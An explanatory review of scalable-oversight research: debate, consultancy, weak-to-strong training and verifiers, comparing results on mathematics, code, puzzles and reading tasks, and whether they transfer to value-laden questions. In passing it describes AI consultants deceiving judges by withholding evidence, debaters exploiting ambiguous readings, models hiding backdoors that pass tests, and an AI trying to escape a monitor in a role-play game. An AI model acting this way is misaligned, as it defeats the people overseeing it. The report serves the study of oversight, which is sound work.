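# Do oversight methods validated on mathematics hold up on open-ended and value-laden tasks?

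## What an answer key does in an oversight experiment

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that can do more than the people or programs in charge of them. Developers today steer language models largely with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so the developer would learn very little from their approval.

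Some tasks are harder for people to supervise than others. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Few people could control a robot's individual joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it lands, so human ratings suffice. On harder tasks, a person cannot judge even the finished result without help, because the behaviour is too difficult to follow or the flaw is too subtle. Oversight methods are meant for these harder tasks. They are procedures by which a less capable or less informed supervisor evaluates or trains a more capable AI system.

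Testing an oversight method requires some way to tell whether the answers it produces are right. Researchers therefore take problems whose answers they know, hide those answers from the supervisor, run the method and compare its results with the hidden answers, which serve as the answer key. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe a fuller version, which Cotra had proposed in 2021 and called "sandwiching". The AI model sits between non-experts, who try to get reliable work out of it, and experts, who stay away until the end and then assess the result. In their example, non-clinicians try to get sound medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. For their own experiment, they scored people against the fixed labels of two multiple-choice datasets instead of using experts,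 and they acknowledged that this narrowed what they could conclude. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also used fixed labels in place of experts, and they replaced the non-experts with weaker language models.

Mathematics suits this kind of experiment well because its answers can be checked. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in AI to rewards that a program can verify, such as numerical solutions, checked proofs and test cases for code, and notes that many tasks of interest have subjective or fuzzy descriptions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) chose mathematics because it gave them labels for evaluation. In training they used the labels only for a comparison run, reasoning that anyone who had such labels would train on them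 directly and would not need an oversight method. They intend the method for tasks such as summarising long documents, open-ended research, value judgements and trade-offs. The experiment therefore tests the method where it is least needed, and its relevance depends on whether the result carries over to those tasks.

### Four methods and one sum

A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 58, so 17 × 24 − 58 = 350 pencils remain. Suppose an AI system makes one mistake, calculating 7 × 24 as 158 instead of 168, and so gets 398 before the giveaway and 340 after it. The supervisor cannot do the whole calculation.

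In debate, AI systems argue before a judge (the person or model that gives the verdict), and at least one of them is free to attack the other's answer. Here one system defends 340 and its opponent defends 350. The opponent only has to point to the step 7 × 24 = 158, because a judge who can't work out 17 × 24 can still add 140 and 28. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter. They also give the larger example of counting the primes in a huge range. If the stated total is false, the count for at least one half of the range must be false too. The opponent names that half, the first debater splits it again, and so on until a single number remains for the judge to test. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty halvings. In the idealised version, where debaters play perfectly, a judge limited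 to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Judging a single system's answers reaches only the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and whether people and real models behave this way is a separate question. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge, so a consultant could argue for 340 with no opponent to point out the error.

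Weak-to-strong training means training a stronger model on labels that a weaker one produced. A small model marks thousands of proposed answers to problems like the pencil problem as right or wrong. It errs often, and perhaps marks 340 as right. Researchers then train a much larger model on those marks. The larger model may learn to reproduce the small one's errors, since it is trained to match those marks. But it may already have learned a good deal of arithmetic before this training, and in that case even faulty marks can be enough to get it to use that arithmetic and mark 340 as wrong. Burns and colleagues hope for this second outcome, in which the supervisor only has to elicit an ability the larger model already has, rather than teach it the task.

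Easy-to-hard generalization avoids faulty labels by training on examples that people can label reliably. For example, a model might train on problems about 3 boxes of 5 pencils, in the hope that it will then do well on 17 boxes of 24. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school word problems, counting those with two or three reasoning steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, contrast this approach, in which a reliable supervisor labels only easy tasks, with weak-to-strong training, in which an unreliable supervisor labels hard ones.

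A learned verifier is a model trained or prompted to score the correctness or quality of another model's output. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from one model, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. For a new problem, the first model again writes 100 solutions, and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest. If the verifier works, a solution ending in the correct answer, 350, scores higher than those ending in 340. Marking only the final answer is known to accept some solutions with faulty reasoning, such as one that takes 7 × 24 to be 158 and then 398 − 58 to be 350, where the two errors cancel. Sun and colleagues tested easy-to-hard generalization by training verifiers on the easier problems of a competition dataset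 and using them to score solutions to the harder ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how, when no exact checker exists, people commonly prompt a language model for a yes-or-no verdict, a method that is weak when a response meets some of its requirements and fails others.

### How researchers turn the key into a score

For weak-to-strong training the standard measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It compares the trained student with its weak supervisor and with a ceiling, which is the same strong model trained on the true labels:

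PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well with the weak labels as it would have with the true ones, and 0 means it was no more accurate than its supervisor.

PGR is a ratio, so a high value can reflect a small absolute gain. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of a gap, but the gap ran only from 72.6% to 77.3%, so the gain was roughly two percentage points. PGR also depends on the choice of floor. Hase and colleagues prefer to measure from the strong model's score with no training, because in their experiments an untrained strong model could greatly outperform a trained weak one. If the student in the example would have scored 70% without training, its supervision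 added 5 points out of a possible 20, and changing only the floor lowers PGR from 0.5 to 0.25.

Debate experiments more often report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the answer key. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how often a judge who didn't weigh the arguments would be right. In their main 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues gave the judge two options and assigned the consultant the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%. If the consultant instead chose its own side and was right on 80% of questions, the same judge would score 80%. Readers also need to know how the judge would have answered unaided, which Kenton's group measured by having judges answer without hearing any argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues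 (2026) instead set up their experiment so that about half of their judges started with the correct general belief.

The base rate of correct answers distorts accuracy most when the judge has to accept or reject a single proposed answer. If 90 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is 90% accurate but catches no errors. A more careful judge who rejects 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 8 of the 90 right ones is more useful but only 88% accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers, penalising both misses and false alarms, and averages the two scores with equal weight. The judge who accepts everything gets 0.47 and the careful one 0.72. The 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when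 the verdicts match the key exactly and around 0 when they carry no information about it. The careful judge gets 0.44, and the one who accepts everything gets 0 by convention.

Researchers also use the answer key in ways that the final score does not show. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against true labels while developing them, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer without labels cannot see when training has passed its best point, and so cannot know when to stop. Researchers who use an answer key to tune a method and decide when to stop training have help that they would lack in real use.

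### What "no ground truth" can mean

All of this requires an answer key. Researchers often say that other tasks have "no ground truth", but the phrase covers three situations that call for different remedies.

Some questions have factual answers that are hard to check because doing so may take rare training, hours of reading, or an experiment. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that people with or working towards a doctorate can err on as many as 40% of sufficiently specialised physics problems, all of which have objective answers. An experimenter with enough money can still pay once for a good answer key to such questions and then hide it.

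Experts sometimes agree that a question has an objective answer but disagree about what it is. Hase's group lists this among the reasons a question can be hard. Money helps less with this kind of difficulty. An answer key can record the majority view of a panel, but a judge who disagrees with that view may be right.

Sometimes the answer depends on values. Two people can accept the same facts about a policy and rank its outcomes differently. The answer key for such a question contains the ranking the experimenter adopted, so "accuracy" means agreement with the people who hold that ranking.

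Kenton's group gave examples of work that lacks labels for three different reasons: summaries of long documents lack them mostly because checking takes a lot of effort, open-ended research because experts disagree, and trade-offs because the answer depends on values. In this report, a checkable task is one whose result a clear procedure can verify. A judgement-heavy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and competent evaluators may disagree on it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about judgement-heavy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. A value-laden task is a judgement-heavy task on which evaluators may disagree because their values differ, even when they agree on the facts.

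| Task | What would settle the answer | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Doing the sum again | Almost nothing |
| Proofs | Checking each step, by hand or by program | Cost, when the proof is long |
| Code | Running tests, then reading what the tests miss | Cost, and sometimes an unclear specification |
| Reading questions | Reading the text | Time |
| Medical claims | Trials and clinical evidence | Cost and expert disagreement; for advice, also the patient's values |
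| Chat preferences | Nothing beyond the raters' choices, except on points of fact | Disagreement and values |
| Political statements | Records, for the factual part only | Values, often mixed with disputed facts |

Even tasks with checkable answers can have faulty answer keys. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers and reports that one rule-based mathematics checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers. A program that compares strings, for example, may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Tests for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong answers. In one study the survey cites, an automated attacker found patches that were known to be incorrect but passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. Formal proof is stricter, but a proof-checking program certifies only that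 the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to judge whether that statement captures the intended problem.

When Burns and colleagues trained models on comparisons between chatbot replies, they counted a prediction as correct if it matched the reply that a human rater had preferred. The resulting accuracy figure looks just like the one for arithmetic, but a second rater might have preferred the other reply without making a mistake. Researchers who want an answer key for judgement-heavy work have to build it in some way from human judgements like these.

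### What mathematics might be supplying

The pencil problem has one answer, anyone with a calculator can check it in seconds, and the wrong solution goes wrong at an identifiable place, the 158. Each of the four methods seems to use at least one of these properties. The debater who defended 350 won by locating an error. The recipe of Cobbe and colleagues, with 100 solutions to each of some 7,500 training problems, needs about 750,000 right-or-wrong marks, which is feasible only when marking takes almost no effort. Training on easy problems assumes that "correct" means the same thing on the hard ones. PGR needs labels that are true and not merely popular, because otherwise its ceiling is only a model that predicts the same raters more closely.

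Other kinds of work may have some of these properties without the others. A question about a long story may have one defensible answer, and a quotation may locate the evidence for it, but checking means reading the story. Many different programs can satisfy the same tests. A medical claim can be true or false yet hard to check. An opponent may see an error in how a political argument weighs priorities, while the speaker sees none. In principle, comparing results across tasks can therefore show which properties a method depends on, because a method that keeps working without a property did not depend on it.

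Does a method's success on mathematics depend on the single answer, the easy check, or the error that someone can locate? *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised a version of this question about the debate method, asking whether its central assumption holds outside "domains of easily fact-checkable statements". Eight years later, Elasky and colleagues, who tested debate on code and logic puzzles, still describe its transfer to less verifiable work as a hypothesis.

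## Debate compared across reading, mathematics, code and science questions

Before 2024, researchers mostly tested debate as an oversight method on questions about a short story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues then ran the first broad comparison. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and turned every question into a choice between one right and one wrong answer.

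| Type | Question sets | What the debaters have that the judge lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with a hidden text | QuALITY (science-fiction stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), GPQA-extractive (hard science questions with an expert's explanation) | The text, and more ability if the judge is a weaker model |
| Closed | GSM8KQA (school mathematics solved in code), PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles), GPQA (the science questions without the explanation), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Only more ability, if the judge is a weaker model |
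| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | Nothing, because the same model judged and debated |

One task covers both mathematics and code. For each school word problem, a language model wrote 32 short Python programs. The researchers ran them and kept one that produced the right answer and one that did not. The debaters then argued over which was correct.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's strongest model in the study, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. As a baseline, each judge answered the questions without help. On the reading tasks, the judges also answered with access to the full text, which gives a rough upper limit on their performance. In consultancy, each question was run twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and the judge could question the consultant.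 In debate, two copies of the model argued against each other for three rounds. Kenton's group also analysed "open" versions, in which the AI argues for the answer it would have chosen itself.

### Large gains in reading, small ones in mathematics and code

On the reading tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering directly without the text. Gemma 7B did no better after a debate than alone. All four judges did best when they read the text themselves.

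On the closed tasks, debate again beat consultancy, but its advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate than alone (p = 0.037), while for Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B did better without the debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton's group gave most weight to the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, since Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no less capable than the debaters. They concluded that debate brought little or no benefit on these tasks. The one positive result is fragile because it comes from one of many comparisons. The tests also pool mathematics and code with logic, science and general knowledge, so they cannot show a benefit for mathematics in particular. Carro and colleagues, who in 2026 measured each judge's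 accuracy before the debate began, describe their own results as consistent with these mixed findings.

The failures help to explain why. Kenton's group read 12 debates on the logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their best judge, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, Gemini had made a logical error of its own, often even though the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The judge in the pencil problem, by contrast, could redo the disputed step.

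A weak judge may therefore need a different procedure. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With the consensus format, the weakest judge gained 6.3% on average, but two stronger judges lost 3.7% and 2.8%. Elasky and colleagues are more hopeful about debate itself and report that it helps weak judges reward stronger models.

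### Why a hidden text favours debate

A judge who can't read the story starts with almost no evidence about which answer is right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before hearing any argument in 91% of debates. Almost any relevant passage would help them, and the debaters can supply such passages. A program marks each quotation that matches the text word for word, so a debater can quote selectively but cannot invent a quotation without the judge knowing. If one side leaves out an awkward passage, the other can quote it.

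In a closed mathematics problem, the judge already has all the facts, so the debaters can only offer reasoning. No program verifies that reasoning, and a judge too weak to solve the problem may also be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested how much the quotations contribute. Debaters could only quote in one version, could only argue in another, and did both in the usual version. Judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because free prose gave the debater on the wrong side more room to persuade. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who responded said they relied mainly on the quotations.

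This fits poorly with the theory behind debate, which depends on opponents exposing each other's errors. Kenton's group noted this and added that extra rounds of argument had not improved judge accuracy on the story questions either. If the benefit came from rebuttal, more rounds should increase it. But the version with quotations alone is still a contest, since two opposed sides choose what the judge sees.

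### Four reading studies that seem to disagree

The role of quotations also helps explain apparently conflicting results on QuALITY, a set of hard questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer and to pick supporting excerpts. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the answers, with the whole story available. Workers did best with the excerpts alone, and adding the arguments brought no clear improvement. The two arguments did not respond to each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals. They also selected judges more carefully and allowed up to five minutes per judgement, but again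 found no significant effect.

Studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues gave the judge no access to the story. Michael's group recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and used GPT-4 as the debater in a separate condition. Khan's group used GPT-4-Turbo to generate 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive.

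| Study | Who argued | What the judge could see of the story | Correct with debate | Correct in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Paid writers | All of it, for a limited time | 72% | 75% with excerpts but no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
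| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% unaided |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 76% | 54% with consultancy, 48% unaided |

The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a reader who already has the excerpts and can look at the story, while the later studies tested whether two debaters with quotations help a judge who otherwise has no access to the story, so both sets of results can be right. In 2022 the excerpts helped and the arguments did not, which fits what Khan's group found when they separated quotations from arguments. Other differences may also have contributed to the different results, such as the judges' chance to question the human debaters in Michael's study.

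GPT-4's poor performance as a debater in 2023 is consistent with this pattern. It quoted less than half as much per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. In Khan's study, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. Debate in that study recovered about 60% of the gap between an unaided judge and a judge who has the text (the PGR measure). This is an impressive figure for one task, but Khan's group said that it depends on verifiable evidence. Without such evidence, the dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

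### Consultancy is a weak opponent

Debate's most consistent success across these studies is beating consultancy, and much of that success comes from how consultancy is designed. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and tries equally hard for either answer. Michael's group intended this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound right to people who cannot check. The single adviser is much more realistic than the 50% error rate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

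Dishonest consultants win mainly by leaving out evidence. Michael's group traced 52% of the errors in human consultancies to judges who failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, and Khan's group traced 74% of theirs to the same cause. The judge can ask for contrary evidence, but if the consultant offers none, there may be none or the consultant may be hiding it. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was so bad at deceiving judges that they were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). This is probably why debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was used.

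Khan's group found that judge accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters but fell with more persuasive consultants. Kenton's group saw a similar rise with stronger debaters on reading tasks but little on closed tasks. Advocates of debate hope that training debaters with the judge's verdicts as the reward will make honesty the winning strategy, but neither group trained them this way. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did, and found that judge accuracy grew with debater strength. Models trained to debate also helped the judge more than pairs of separately trained consultants did, even in a one-turn format where neither side could answer the other.

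The open versions in Kenton's study are a fairer test of consultancy. The researchers reused existing conversations, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model would have given on its own. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images, so a judge can score well by trusting the model. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did worse with debate.

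The judges in open consultancy found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also rejected some right ones. A user who wants the most correct answers now might reasonably prefer the consultant. For training, debate looks better, because a judge who approves the model's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them.

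### When the gap widens

Four judges give only a rough idea of what happens as an AI system pulls further ahead of its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that the overseer wins:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

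Engels and colleagues measured models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbot replies. They then gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as adversary in four games. An overseer with the same rating as its adversary wins 50% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. They fitted lines showing how the overseer and adversary ratings changed with general ability.

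Debate followed Kenton's set-up, with the judge as overseer. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them. In Backdoor Code, the adversary hides a flaw in a program that must still pass its tests, and the overseer has to find the flaw. Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides whether the AI escaped.

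In debate, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed roughly flat. The researchers had expected this of the debaters, since a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. Stronger attackers were better at producing working backdoors, but those backdoors were no harder to detect.

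Engels and colleagues estimated that when a model is 400 points stronger than its overseer in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These estimates already allow for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one, with the number of links chosen to maximise success. The debate estimate is less than two points above the 50% a judge would score by guessing, whereas random players almost never win the other games. It also rests on only 20 TruthfulQA questions, all with known answers, and on trends extrapolated from models of early 2025. It gives little reason to expect that debate would work across a wide gap in ability, but it is too rough to show that debate would fail.

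### The questions all have keys

In 2022–2024, debate had its clearest successes on stories with hidden text. Those successes did not fully carry over to mathematics, code and science, even though every question there still had an answer key. The worry that success on mathematics overstates a method's reach therefore needs some adjustment for debate.

None of these studies tests debate on questions without a clear correct answer, and the researchers tried to exclude doubtful questions. Kenton's group dropped business ethics from the MMLU exam questions because it lacked clearly right and wrong answers. Khan's group used only story questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. These choices are sensible for an experiment that has to score a judge's answers, but they also remove the cases in which competent readers disagree.

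Some ambiguous questions got through anyway. Of 12 TruthfulQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged, Kenton's group found 6 in which the question was naturally ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by reading it in a way that suited its answer. Michael's debaters rated the official answer as totally arguable 10% of the time, even though the questions had passed a similar filter. Judges in that study had to guess which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Michael and colleagues point out that in real use there is no such author. The right reading of an unclear question may depend on the asker's values and goals, and a debater could talk the judge into a framing that works against the judge's own interests.

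They also say that debate might behave differently on political and ethical questions, and note that their judges started with no strong opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later recruited judges who already held mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19, though it still scored them against factual answers.

The reading results suggest that debate could help with value-laden questions by supplying missing facts. If two people disagree about a housing policy partly because one has not seen the figures on rents, debaters with a trusted source can provide them. If both people have the same figures and still rank the outcomes differently, the debaters have no unseen evidence left to quote.

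## When a critic helps a weaker judge on code and logic

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did little for judges who could already see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues tested that situation again in 2026 with newer models and a different form of debate. Their judge sees the task and one proposed answer, and a second AI system can help only by showing whether that answer is right.

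The study used two sets of problems with dependable answer keys. The first was 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. The second was the 120 evaluation puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few worked examples and applies it to a new grid, and the answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the hidden solution.

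### The proposer, the critic and the judge

A proposer writes a solution. A critic, played by the same model, reads it and either agrees or disagrees. The two then write two rounds of speeches, working at the same time so that neither sees the other's speech for that round. A weaker model, the judge, reads all of this and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

In this proposer–critic debate, neither side has to defend an answer it believes is wrong, and the critic may agree with the proposer. Elasky's team compared it with open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends its solution without a critic. They also ran two shorter versions, one showing the judge only the solution and the other adding the critic's opening statement.

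### Scoring a judge who tends to agree

When most solutions are right, accuracy overstates how well a judge performs if it tends to agree, so Elasky's team scores judges by macro-F1. The results for one pairing of models show how the two measures differ.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the proposer and critic, and Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. Of the 120 puzzle solutions, 75 were right and 45 were wrong. The table below converts the published percentages to counts. Its first row shows a hypothetical judge that accepts every solution.

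| Judge | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 62.5% | 0.38 |
| After consultancy | 74 | 1 | 22 | 23 | 80.8% | 0.77 |
| After debate | 75 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 91.7% | 0.91 |

Each of the two scores that macro-F1 averages, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones, comes from the same formula:

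F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

After consultancy, the judge caught 23 wrong solutions, missed 22 and rejected 1 right one, so F1 for wrong solutions is 46 / (46 + 22 + 1) = 0.67. The same calculation for right solutions gives 0.87, and macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.77. The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of zero for wrong solutions and a macro-F1 of 0.38.

Macro-F1 has its own bias, which favours judges who use both labels. If half the solutions are right, a judge who flips a coin scores about 0.50 and one who accepts a random 90% of them scores about 0.40, though both are guessing. This bias can't explain the Gemini result, because accuracy also rose. After debate, the judge accepted fewer than half as many wrong solutions and rejected no right ones.

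### Three pairings gained and two did not

| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone by the stronger model | Solved alone by the judge | Debate's gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
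| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The last two results rule out gains of more than about three to five points, but not smaller ones. In the three successful pairings, false endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all solutions. The drop is larger as a share of wrong solutions alone. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 49% of them after consultancy and 22% after debate, while Opus 4.5 accepted 70% after consultancy and 47% after debate.

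Part of the 14-point gain for the Qwen pairing arose because the original instructions lowered the judge's score after consultancy, the baseline for comparison. They told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to trace the program itself before deciding. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while the score after debate barely changed. The gain fell to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate. With a judge as large as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points under the original instructions and 1.9 under the simpler ones, and the 1.9-point gain was not statistically significant. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with simpler instructions, so it is unknown whether the original instructions also inflated those gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points.

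Telling the judge to be careful made it worse. In some of the transcripts, it responded by reporting bugs that didn't exist. One program passed all its tests, and the proposer and critic had both correctly called it sound. The judge rejected it because a certain line would supposedly corrupt the end of a list, but the line just above prevented that.

Adding a second independent consultant did not significantly improve the judge's performance on the larger Qwen pairing, and it made the judge worse on the smaller one. The gain on code therefore did not come merely from giving the judge more model output to read.

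### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky's team propose that debate helps when two conditions are both met. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. They measure this critic–judge gap as a difference in macro-F1. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them and decide whether to believe them.

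The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, including the two in which debate had no effect, so this difference doesn't explain why debate helped only some judges. In those two pairings, the critic was little or no better than the judge. The gap between critic and judge was slightly negative for gpt-oss and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pair.

In one of the successful transcripts, the judge checked the critic's claim before relying on it. The task was to write a program that builds a tree (a set of points joined in branches) whose branch sizes add up to a requested total. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and approved the program. In the debate, the critic gave a formula for the smallest possible total. The judge rederived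 the formula, then tested the program on a tree of three points with a requested total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

The gpt-oss judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic pointed out that a program fails when the input is 0. The judge replied that the program has a special rule for 0, although it has none, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

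Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts against a questionnaire to measure how often judges did their own checking. Among correct verdicts, the judges in the three successful pairings did so in 91–100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but labelling error is unlikely to explain a fall from 82% to 31%.

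The evidence that a gap between critic and judge matters is stronger than the evidence that checking matters. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of the critic itself, but a judge who merely copied a good critic would do the same. With gpt-oss, the critic was no better than the judge, so even a diligent judge had little to gain. The gap and the checking were both present in three pairings and both absent in two, so the scores can't show how much checking adds. Checking would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead the judge, but the critics in this experiment weren't trained to win.

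The researchers say that five pairings support a hypothesis but do not establish a law. They also say the puzzles were much harder than the code, so differences in general ability may be part of the explanation. In every pairing, the critic and judge came from the same model family and might miss the same errors.

### When the tests were wrong

Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results in February 2026. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. Showing the judge only the proposed solutions, without any speeches, worked at least as well as either. Debate did worst when both debaters had proposed wrong solutions. On Python problems, with GPT-5-mini debating and GPT-5-nano judging, the judge was right in 11% of these cases after debate and 62% after consultancy. The judge seemed to answer as if one of two confident debaters had to be right.

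The answer key was partly at fault. The problems came from BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and a later audit flagged defects in 57% of the original tasks. One task required a date series that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the judge's verdict was scored as wrong. Such defects hurt debate in particular, because a critic can truthfully say that a reasonable program will fail the test.

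Faulty tests don't fully explain the February results. In the single-proposer version with GPT-5 models, debate also trailed consultancy on ARC-AGI grid puzzles, which have exact answers, by 72.6% to 78.0%. It led only when the researchers selected the best of four speeches. The judges were small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, so weak checking may be the reason, though the researchers proposed only afterwards that debate depends on good checking.

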